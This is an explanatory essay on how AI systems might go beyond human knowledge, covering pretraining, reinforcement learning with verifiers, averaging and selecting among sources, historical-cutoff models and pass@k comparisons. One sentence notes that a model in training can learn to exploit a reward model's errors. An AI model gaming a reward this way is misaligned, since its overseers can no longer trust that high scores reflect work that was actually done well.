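# Where Superhuman AI Knowledge Comes From: Pretraining, Reinforcement Learning, Search and Experiment

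## The question and the terms it needs

AI systems now produce superhuman knowledge, meaning true results or reliable skills that no person or group had before. Examples include proofs that settle long-open mathematical problems, and chess and Go play better than any human champion's. Most of today's leading systems began by learning from human writing, so it is not obvious how they went beyond it. The possible sources are the writing itself, later training on outcomes that a machine can check, the systems' play against copies of themselves, long computation on a single question, and experiments.

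The Unique Games Conjecture is a useful case. It concerns problems in which many constraints have to hold at the same time. Roughly, as Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains, such a problem can be extremely hard even for someone who would settle for a poor approximation. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a proof by one of its internal models, along with a certificate that lets a computer check every step. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked toward a proof for many years. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes her first reaction: the proof invents "a completely new bizarre code". (A code, in this field, is a redundant way of writing information down, so that a test can catch errors by looking at a few places.)

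Where did that code come from? Moshkovitz did not recognize it from the literature, but the proof cites a great deal of earlier work, and the code may have been implicit there. It may owe more to the model's training, which OpenAI had begun only on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. Or the model may have first arrived at it while working on the problem. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result in the October release at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, and *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

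The source of a model's knowledge matters for oversight. If the model already holds the knowledge in terms it learned from human text, a less capable supervisor may be able to bring it out with good questions or rough labels. If the knowledge came from search or experience that involved no people, the supervisor may need an independent way to check each result.

### Training, checking and thinking time

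Pretraining is the stage at which a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large, mostly human-written collection. Each training step adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make the piece that actually follows more probable. The base model is the network after pretraining and before any further training. It assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and users get an answer by sampling, which means drawing one piece after another according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore produce a wrong answer on one attempt and a right one on the next.

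Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes after pretraining. The model makes attempts, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes the form common in mathematics and programming. The model samples a group of candidate solutions to each problem, an automatic check identifies the correct ones, and the update raises their probability. If every candidate is wrong, the update has no correct solution to make more likely. The paper criticizes standard RL because this happens on the problems that most need a new way of reasoning.

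The automatic check, called a verifier, can be a proof checker, a test suite or a measurement that scores an answer. The usual alternative is a reward model, a second network trained on human preferences or labels to score answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends verifiers wherever a task allows one. A program that runs tests returns the same score every time, uses almost no compute and is unaffected by flattery. A reward model only approximates what people want, and a model in training can learn to exploit its errors. But no verifier can determine whether a reply was helpful, so reward models are still used for open-ended tasks. In mathematics, the verifier is often Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

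Inference-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it. A model can use it to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, or to make many separate attempts. Sheryl Hsu, an OpenAI researcher who worked on the company's Mathematical Olympiad system, told Scientific American that letting the model think for hours gave "surprising gains". *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that each of the October 2026 results took 1 to 20 million pieces of text and cost between $100 and $1,000.

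Weak supervision means training or judging a model with labels from a less capable person or model. The supervisor grades answers to questions it could not reliably answer itself, and gets some of the grades wrong. People who oversee a system with superhuman knowledge are in this position whenever they lack a verifier.

### What it means for a model to "contain" an answer

Arguments about where a model's knowledge came from are often about whether the model "already had" the answer. People use that phrase in at least three senses, and some of their disagreements disappear once they specify which one they mean.

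In the most literal sense, the answer is **stored**, meaning that somebody wrote it down, the training text included it, and the right question retrieves it. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that AI had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The solutions were already in the literature, but the problems were so obscure that few people had noticed (Binder 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). Critics who denied that this was a discovery were right, because a person had found the solutions first, whether the system recalled them or looked them up. Critics who make the same complaint about the Unique Games proof must mean something else, because there was no earlier proof to store.

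An answer that nobody wrote down may still be **within reach of sampling**, meaning that it turns up if one samples the model a practical number of times. The standard measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For 256 attempts, this probability is about 92% when p is one in a hundred and about 0.03% when p is one in a million.

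Researchers draw the boundary of a model's ability at different places on this scale. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* allows a large but finite number of attempts, and counts the boundary as moved if the model becomes able to solve previously unsolved problems within the same number. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) allows unlimited attempts, so any problem the model has a nonzero chance of solving is inside the boundary. These definitions can lead researchers to opposite conclusions about the same model and data. Suppose RL raises the chance of solving a problem from one in a million to one in ten. With a budget of 256 attempts, the model has almost certainly gained an ability, but with unlimited attempts it has only become more efficient at something it could already do.

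The finite version seems more useful for language models. Ordinary sampling gives every text some probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts a base model "can" produce any proof short enough to fit in its output, including any such proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. In the finite version, though, the length limit on each attempt matters as well as the number of attempts, as *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) points out. Base models tend to write longer or less disciplined reasoning than their RL-trained versions, so a tight limit cuts off more of the base models' answers and can distort the comparison.

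Finally, an answer may only **follow in principle** from what the model knows. A theorem follows from its axioms, and in that sense a page of axioms contains every proof that can be derived from them. That sense is too broad to explain anything, but milder versions of the claim are common and reasonable. When OpenAI announced earlier in 2026 that a model had disproved a conjecture in discrete geometry, it noted that the key ingredients came from algebraic number theory, a very different part of mathematics. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, an essay on what frontier AI has done in mathematics in 2026, classifies most of the results as either counterexamples or new applications of known techniques that experts did not know or did not think of using. Two readers who agree on all the facts of such a case will still disagree about whether human text contained the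 result, because the techniques were all there, or the model discovered it, because nobody had put them together. It would help to know how much work lay between the known techniques and the new result. OpenAI took a step toward this after verifying the proof, by measuring how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of inference-time compute.

### The elicitation reading

Elicitation means getting a model to use abilities it already has or report what it already represents. On the elicitation reading, later training and weak labels mainly bring out what pretraining put there. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites many papers for the RL part of this reading, which is that RL mainly makes the base model produce solutions it could already find, while somewhat reducing the variety of its answers. This effect is often called sharpening.

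The best-known evidence comes from Yue and colleagues (2025), who compared base models with their RL-trained versions on pass@k. The RL-trained model does better when each model gets one attempt, but the base model catches up or overtakes it when each gets a great many. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) lists other results that point the same way. Karan and Du recovered much of RL's gain by changing how they sampled from the model, and Shao and colleagues recovered much of it by training on spurious rewards, which do not track whether an answer is correct. The spurious-reward result is especially suggestive because such rewards cannot have taught the model the right answers, so whatever improved must already have been in the model.

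People who hold this view tend to interpret weak supervision the same way. In weak-to-strong experiments, a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels ends up better than the weaker model. This makes sense if the labels only have to indicate which of the strong model's existing abilities to use.

Most of this is a claim about what models can reach by sampling, and much of the evidence comes from competition problems that base models sometimes solve unaided. Its implications for a proof nobody had found before are less clear. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) offers a version of the reading that leaves room for such cases. It accepts that RL can take part in creating a capability, but argues that reward alone only shifts probability among things the model can already reach. When developers combine reward with search, interaction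 or new information, the whole system can reach things the model could not, and the paper credits the combination rather than RL itself.

### The argument from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict instead that agents will acquire superhuman capabilities "by learning predominantly from experience", by which they mean data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment. David Silver worked on DeepMind's game-playing systems, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning.

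Part of their argument is that AI developers have already used, or will soon use, most of the human data that could improve a strong model in mathematics, coding and science. That data also doesn't contain new theorems or scientific breakthroughs. Experience does not run out in the same way, because an agent that gets stronger generates data at its new level, but it soon outgrows any fixed recipe for synthetic data.

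Silver and Sutton also think that human judgment limits what a system can learn. If an expert scores an idea before anyone has tried it, the system cannot learn strategies that the expert fails to appreciate. They would replace such scores with "grounded rewards" that come from the environment, such as exam results for a language tutor or tensile strength for an agent that designs materials. In their view, imitation also passes on mistakes. An agent that had learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by animism, and one from 300 years ago by Newtonian mechanics. People moved past each of these ways of thinking by testing ideas against the world, and Silver and Sutton expect that AI systems will have to do the same.

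Their main examples are AlphaZero, which found new strategies in chess and Go by playing against itself, and AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for formal mathematics. AlphaProof started with about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs, and its RL algorithm then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. Investors have taken the argument seriously. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Silver's new company, which is committed to reaching superintelligence through RL, raised $1.1 billion in seed funding.

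Sutton has since put the point more strongly. *强化学习之父* ("The Father of Reinforcement Learning") (Jin, 2026) reports that he said at a conference in July 2026 that current AI models mainly pass on human knowledge and cannot discover knowledge independently. The October proofs are hard to reconcile with this claim. They fit the 2025 essay better, because it counted language models that learn through RL as an early sign of the transition to experience.

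The main objection is that these agents still start from human text. AlphaProof started with a hundred thousand human proofs, and the language-model agents that Silver and Sutton describe were all pretrained. On the elicitation reading, experience may do little more than bring out what the text already made possible. Silver and Sutton partly concede this, noting that experience and human data "are not exact opposites" and that earlier RL agents succeeded in games and simulators but never progressed to open-ended problems in the real world. The systems that achieved breadth were trained on human data.

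Their remaining claim is that experience will come to dwarf human data, and AlphaProof's ratio of experience to human data was already about a thousand to one. That ratio does not show how much the human data contributed, because the human proofs may have made the other hundred million possible. AlphaZero shows that a system can learn without human examples, but it played games whose rules decide every result. A good test for open-ended subjects would vary the human data a system starts with and keep its later experience fixed.

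## What training on human text can yield beyond any one person's knowledge

Pretraining teaches a network to reproduce human writing, and the network can acquire broader knowledge than any one of the writers. A good chatbot can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky, and hardly anyone is an expert in all three. A network can also outperform the most capable person it imitates on a single task, but only under certain conditions.

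### Why predicting text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, gave the best-known argument that training on human text need not limit a model to human ability. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he imagines a web page that lists large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The person who made the list only had to choose pairs of primes and multiply them, but a model reading from left to right sees each product first and has to factor it to predict what comes next. Yudkowsky does not expect language models to manage this for large primes, so the example shows only that a predictor may need more ability than the writer had.

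More ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. Scientists run an experiment and write down what happened, but a model predicting their results section has to foresee the outcome. Even human mistakes can be hard to predict. Yudkowsky compares a model that predicts them to an actress who knows a person well enough to play that person's errors without being as error-prone herself. Such a model's ability might not show in its output, because the most accurate continuation of a mediocre essay is also mediocre.

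Reviewers on the forum where the post appeared mostly accepted its conclusion but disputed some of the reasoning. One objection is that calling a GPT's training task harder than "being an actual human" seems to compare a task with a level of ability. People also face tasks that nobody does perfectly. Another is that the best possible score on a training objective is a poor guide to the score a particular network will reach. A network that cannot factor large numbers can still reduce its error by learning more names and dates. So the argument shows that training on text keeps rewarding improvement past the human level, but not how far a real model will get.

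### How averaging cancels errors

Suppose three judges answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78% of the time. A majority of eleven such judges is right 92% of the time.

A model trained on many people's answers can produce the result of such a vote without anyone organizing one. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a chess position and the rest divide evenly among six mistakes. A model that has learned these frequencies gives the best move a probability of 40% and each mistake 10%. With ordinary sampling, it finds the best move as often as the players did. Lowering the temperature, a sampling setting, shifts probability toward the likeliest outputs. At a temperature of 0.5, the usual formula squares each probability and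 rescales the results to add up to one, which raises the best move to 73%. Near a temperature of zero, the model plays the best move almost every time, even though most players missed it, because more players chose it than any single mistake.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) made this precise in *Transcendence*. A model "transcends" if it scores higher on average than the best of the experts who produced its training data. They prove that if all the experts are equally likely to answer any given question, a perfect imitator never transcends with ordinary sampling. Its answers are a blend of the experts' answers, so its average score is the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best expert's. At sufficiently low temperatures, the imitator does transcend, provided that its most likely answer to each question is better on average than the best expert's.

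They tested this on chess by training small networks on games from the online server Lichess, whose records for January to October 2023 held about a billion games. They trained each network only on games by players below a maximum rating of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training text included each game's moves and result, but no ratings, board positions or rules. Each network then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of strength, and lost any game in which it failed five times to produce a legal move.

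At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. For the 1000-rated network, low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. One would expect this if weak players play reasonably well until they blunder at a critical moment, and different players blunder in different ways.

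Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third network failed because its data was not varied enough. In positions that occurred often, the players' choices became less varied as the rating limit rose. A 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but the gap between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players is not just a matter of random mistakes. Players rated 1500 mostly share the same gaps in understanding, which a vote among them cannot fill. This explanation seems plausible, but it rests on three networks, and the measure of variety leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat.

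The effect is also far from superhuman chess, since many amateurs are rated above 1500. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not devise.

### Choosing whom to believe

Voting works badly when most people are wrong in the same way, as they often are about subjects they have not studied. A model can still do well if it learns which source to follow on which question.

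Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, studied this with a network of facts about fictional entities, which could not have appeared in pretraining data. They gave simulated experts a mixture of true and false beliefs about these entities, had them write paragraphs, and trained language models on the paragraphs. The first experiment reproduced the averaging result. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts and made independent errors, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero. With ordinary sampling, its accuracy stayed close to a single expert's.

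In the second experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but knew some subjects much better than others and wrote about those more often. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate. Its accuracy also rose as the experts kept more closely to the subjects they knew best.

For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues derive a condition that has to hold if the model is to beat both:

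E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

Here r is how well each expert answers a question, g is the probability that text on that question comes from that expert, and E is the average over the test questions. This means the better expert on a question must also tend to write more of the text about it. That is probably true in physics, because physicists write most of the technical text, but it may not be true in nutrition or investing, where people who know little write a great deal.

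Selecting among its sources gives a model broader knowledge than any one person has, but somebody already knew each answer. To reach an answer nobody knew, the model has to use its sources in some other way.

### Putting separate facts together

The third experiment by Abreu and colleagues used questions that no single expert could answer. For example, one person might know where a writer was born, and another might know which river runs through that town. Neither could name the river in the writer's birthplace, but someone who had read both could. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter language model on the individual facts, along with examples of two-step questions that one expert could answer. They then tested it on two-step questions that required combining facts from different experts.

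The model recalled the single facts almost perfectly, yet it answered only 34% of the crossing questions correctly, against 20% for simple statistical shortcuts. Training on more examples of combination had helped steadily, but the supply was limited. Rephrasing the single facts in more varied ways raised the figure to 37%, while letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it past 60%. Once the model has named the town, the remaining question is an ordinary one that one of the experts could answer.

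This makes it harder to say what a model "already has". If asked for immediate answers, this model would have seemed to lack most of the combined facts, although it had learned both halves of nearly all of them. Some of what a network can derive from human text appears only when it can work through a problem before answering.

Scientists were joining separate findings in this way long before language models. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed that one body of medical research reported that fish oil made blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump. Another reported unusually viscous blood in people with Raynaud's disease, a condition in which small blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow in the cold. Researchers in the two areas rarely cited one another. Swanson combined the findings and proposed that fish oil might help people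 with Raynaud's. He needed no new data to make the proposal because he had read both literatures, but clinical testing was needed to find out whether it was true. Researchers now call this approach literature-based discovery.

Pretraining puts both literatures, and thousands of others, into one network. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo et al., 2024) tests whether that helps with forecasting, using a benchmark called BrainBench. The benchmark pairs recent abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* with altered versions that report different results. Human experts picked the version they thought was real. For each language model, the researchers took the version whose text the model predicted better as its choice. The language models did better than the experts, and a model further trained on neuroscience papers did better still. The models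 were also right more often when they were more confident.

This is close to Yudkowsky's example of predicting a results section, except that someone had already chosen the experiment and narrowed the outcome to two possibilities. Proposing a result worth testing is harder. The models may also reach their answers differently from an expert. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text written backward also excelled at BrainBench. This suggests statistical patterns in the literature carry much of the information, and that a model can use them without following an argument in the order its author wrote it. The forecasts are still useful, but there may be no reasoning behind them that a scientist could check.

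### Errors everyone shares and facts nobody wrote down

Voting can also reduce accuracy. If each of eleven judges is right only 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question, because a common misconception misleads most of them, the majority is right only 25% of the time. Lowering the temperature then makes a model more consistently wrong. Selection doesn't help either if every source contains the misconception, and combining facts only spreads the error to new conclusions. A model might still detect that a shared belief conflicts with other things people have written, but it would need more than averaging and selection to do so.

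Other facts are missing altogether. In their work on false statements by language models, Kalai and Vempala distinguish arbitrary facts from systematic ones. The year a novel came out is arbitrary, so a model has to have read it somewhere. But a model can correctly compare two decimal numbers it has never seen together, because the comparison follows a rule. Text can therefore support conclusions that nobody has written down, but only when it contains relevant information. If nobody has made a measurement and existing theory does not predict its result, the result has to come from an experiment.

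Scientific discoveries often fall between these two kinds. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, describe a frontier of statements that the training data makes plausible but doesn't settle. A model that makes such statements will produce both discoveries and falsehoods. If the statements have an average probability γ of being true, the expected ratio of discoveries to falsehoods is γ/(1 − γ). When γ is one in ten, for example, that is one discovery for every nine falsehoods. A model can improve the ratio by staying close to what people already know, but then its discoveries will be more incremental.

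In this theory, the probability a model should give to unseen truths depends on how many facts appear exactly once in its training data. This follows a classical method for estimating how much a sample has missed. A naturalist who has seen many species only once should expect to find more new ones, while one who has seen every species dozens of times has probably found most of them. Let μ be the number of facts that occur once, divided by the number of training documents. If the sample is large and the model's probabilities are well calibrated, the expected probability of producing a discovery lies roughly between α(1 − ρ)μ and βμ. α and β are the lowest and highest chances of truth on the frontier, and ρ is the share of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier, where claims are arbitrary and almost all false.

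Uzunoglu and colleagues then trained models on datasets in which they controlled this rate. In materials science, the models proposed chemical formulas with specified properties, and in genomics they proposed changes to DNA sequences that would produce a desired pattern of gene regulation. In two model families, training on more facts that occurred only once led to more discoveries, and the diversity of the training data did not explain the difference. The link weakened when repeated training made the models less well calibrated.

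In these experiments, "discovery" meant recovering answers that people already knew, from test sets that postdated the models' training. The results still matter for supervision. If true and false conjectures come from the same part of a model's distribution, a supervisor cannot tell them apart only by how plausible they are to the model, so someone has to check them.

### The 1911 test and models that have read only old books

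A direct way to test what text can yield is to remove a known discovery from it, along with everything written afterward, and see whether a model makes the discovery again. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that in February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He thinks a system that could do this would have artificial general intelligence.

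The case is demanding because Einstein had so little data. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that neither generalizing from observations nor deducing consequences from accepted premises could have produced the theory, because observations were too scarce and Einstein had to invent the premises. Zahavy thinks a language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly do the rest, but that language models are "structurally incapable" of the jump to the assumptions. The mathematics of 2026 doesn't settle whether he is right. Proving a stated conjecture is deduction, which Zahavy grants that models can do. But some of that year's proofs required inventing an object nobody had described, such as the strange code in the Unique Games proof, and that looks at least a little like a jump.

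Early attempts at Hassabis's test have mostly failed. Science and Technology Daily (2026), a Chinese newspaper summarizing a feature in *Nature*, describes Machina Mirabilis, a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained only on material from before 1900. Hla gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the elevator thought experiment that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it did not develop the suggestion. Most of its answers imitated the language of old physics without showing any grasp of how the phenomena were related.

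In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a larger model with a later cutoff. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion pieces of English text from before 1931. They measured how surprising short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were to the model. Surprise rose for events after the cutoff, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. They also gave such models a few examples of Python, a programming language created decades after 1930, and asked for new programs. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one of the better answers, a model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. The models improve slowly at this task as they get larger.

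These failures are weak evidence so far, because the models are small and their text is poor. Levine and colleagues found that training on conventional machine transcriptions of old pages was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions, although simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Their model also does worse than an otherwise identical one trained on the modern web, even on questions that would have made sense in 1930. They estimate that they could collect more than a trillion pieces of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far less capable than the systems that produced the mathematics of 2026, so we could infer little from its failure about what a modern system could do with the physics of 1911.

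A success could also mislead, because later knowledge leaks into the training text. Archives misdate documents, and new editions of old books carry modern introductions and footnotes. The 1930 model knows some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test of several historical models on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The models' knowledge generally stopped at their cutoffs, but that did not rule out leakage, and even a correct answer about an earlier event might come from a modern account. For general relativity, a few leaked pages could be enough to invalidate the result.

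*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests another approach, which is to build artificial worlds with hidden laws and see whether an AI system can work them out. Nobody has written about such a world, so the system cannot have learned its laws from training text. The economist and computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues tried something similar with simulated planets that obeyed Newton's laws. According to Science and Technology Daily, their model learned from the data but produced a different, incorrect law for each planetary system instead of the single law of gravity behind them all.

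## How reinforcement learning raises the odds of answers a model could already give

RL with a verifier makes a model's correct answers more probable, but researchers disagree about whether it does anything else. Studies of small open models mostly find large gains in first-attempt accuracy and little or no increase in the range of problems a model can solve, though some of the best-known evidence is weaker than it first appeared.

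### One training step

Most of these studies use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that compares each answer with other answers to the same problem. Suppose the model samples eight answers, and the verifier gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer a reward of 0. The training program then computes an "advantage" for each answer:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

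Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the whole group. If two of the eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. The update makes the tokens (pieces of text) in the correct answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable, in proportion to these advantages. If only one of the eight answers is correct, its advantage is larger, at +2.65.

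If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the problem contributes nothing to the update. If the model answers correctly 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups contain a correct answer. If it answers correctly one time in a million, there is a 94% chance that 64,000 samples will include no correct answer for training to reward.

The model may still improve on such a problem by training on easier ones, because it uses the same weights for all of them. But *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training on other problems can also eliminate the model's rare correct answers to a hard problem, because it makes the model's answers less varied before those correct ones have earned any reward. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) adds that after the model's first correct answer to a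 problem, further updates on that problem still make its answers less varied but cannot expand the set of problems it can solve with many attempts.

### The optimum under a penalty

Developers sometimes penalize the model for straying from the base model. For a single problem, let p(y) be the base model's probability of answer y and π(y) the trained model's. Training then tries to maximize

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β E_π[log(π(y)/p(y))]

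where E_π is an average over the trained model's answers and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

To find the best possible π, define

π\*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/p(y)) + β log Z, and substituting that into J gives

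J(π) = β log Z − β E_π[log(π(y)/π\*(y))]

The first term does not depend on π. The average in the second term is the KL divergence between π and π\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. So π\* is the optimum. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) state the same result in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* and credit it to Korbak and colleagues.

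Under this formula, an answer with zero probability stays at zero, but an answer with a probability near zero can become much more likely. With rewards of 0 and 1, the odds of a correct answer grow by a factor of exp(1/β). When β is 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, which raises a success rate of one in a million to about 2%. When β is 0.05, the factor is about 485 million, which raises the same initial rate to 99.8%.

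The probabilities of all correct answers also grow by the same factor, so their relative proportions stay the same. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Invisible Leash* that this ideal update cannot lower pass@k for any k. When real training does lower it, the cause must be something the formula leaves out, such as the limited number of samples or the weights that all problems share.

Many recent runs, including those that use the popular DAPO recipe, drop the penalty for diverging from the base model. Any model that always answered correctly would then be optimal, no matter how far it had diverged. In practice, sampling limits what the model can learn, because training can reward a correct answer only if the model produces it.

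### Base models that catch up with more attempts

To estimate pass@k, researchers usually draw n answers to each problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the number c that are correct. The estimate for that problem is

1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k that contain no correct answer. With 16 answers, one of them correct, pass@8 comes out at 50%, because half of all groups of eight include the correct one. Putting the observed success rate of 1/16 into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k would give only 40%, and on average that method underestimates pass@k. The score for a benchmark is the average over its problems.

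Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to compare open models before and after RL. In mathematics they tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The six benchmarks ranged from grade-school problems to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard high-school competition. They drew up to 128 or 1,024 answers per problem, depending on the benchmark. They also tested 7- and 14-billion-parameter models on programming and a 7-billion-parameter model on problems with images.

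The base models generally caught up with the trained ones at tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. The pattern was the same in programming and with images. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, including all 19 that its trained version solved.

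Longer training widened the base model's lead when many answers were sampled. On a held-out set of competition problems, 450 steps of GRPO raised the first-attempt accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 10.2% to 28.3% but lowered its pass@256 from 69.1% to 63.9%. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 helped a little, as expected from the zero-signal problem, but the base model still scored higher. Adding a small KL penalty left first-attempt accuracy about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

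The base model did not always overtake the trained one. Yue and colleagues also compared six RL algorithms, including GRPO trained for only 150 steps. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, all six trained models had a pass@256 between 96.4% and 97.4%, slightly above the base model's 96.2%. On the held-out set, they scored between 67.0% and 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. Differences this small may be noise. The results suggest that RL greatly improved accuracy on the first attempt but did little to change how many problems the model could solve given many attempts, until long training began to reduce that number.

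Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, had a different effect. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written by its much larger R1 model. The distilled version scored well above the base model at every k. Distillation avoids the zero-signal problem because the stronger model supplies correct reasoning that the weaker one might never have sampled.

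Wu and colleagues allowed models up to 8,192 attempts per problem on most of the mathematics and up to 16,384 on some puzzles. For each model, they counted the problems that only the RL-trained version solved (gains) and those that only its starting model solved (losses). ProRL-1.5B-v2, which Nvidia researchers trained with RL for an unusually long time, gained 48 problems and lost 175. Two RL-trained models with 14 billion parameters lost 23 problems each, while one gained 8 and the other 16. OLMo-2-0425-1B, from a model family with public training data, gained 83 and lost 104.

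Some of this turnover is due to chance, since even an unchanged model would solve slightly different problems if sampled twice. But chance alone would not explain why all eight models in the comparison lost more problems than they gained.

RL still greatly improved first-attempt accuracy on some problems the starting model could already solve. On a hard graph-coloring task, an earlier ProRL model was right 96% of the time on its first attempt, against 12% for its starting model. With 2,048 attempts, both solved every problem. Someone who can easily check answers could therefore get the same solutions from the weaker model with many more attempts, but RL helps a great deal when answers can't be checked, because the first one is usually right.

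Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset both directly on written solutions and with RL. Direct training matched or exceeded the base model's pass@256 on all six benchmarks, while RL lowered it on four. On Minerva, the RL model was ahead on the first attempt, at 41% against 36%, but after 256 attempts it had solved 55% of the problems, compared with 67% for the model trained on solutions and 63% for the base model.

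### Matching RL by changing how a model samples

If RL mostly favors answers that are already probable under the base model, a better way of sampling might achieve the same result without training. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried to sample from the base model's "power distribution". To define this distribution, they took the base model's probability for each complete answer, raised it to a power (they used 4), and rescaled the results to sum to 1.

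Lowering the temperature has a similar effect, but it works one token at a time, so the results can differ. Suppose one opening leads to a single answer with a probability of 40%, and another leads to three answers with 20% each, or 60% in total. At a temperature of 0.5, the model is more likely to choose the second opening, because 0.6 squared is larger than 0.4 squared. Squaring the probabilities of the complete answers instead favors the first opening, with 0.16 against a total of 0.12 for the other three answers.

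Nobody can compute the power distribution exactly, because that would require adding up every possible answer. Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly picking a random point in an answer, rewriting everything after it, and accepting or rejecting the new version according to how probable the base model rates each one. This took nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Their accuracy on MATH-500, in percent, was:

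| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling recovered about 86% of RL's gain, and low-temperature sampling alone recovered more than half. The result for Microsoft's Phi model is weak evidence because RL hardly improved that model. Power sampling beat RL at programming for all three models, but the RL training used only math problems.

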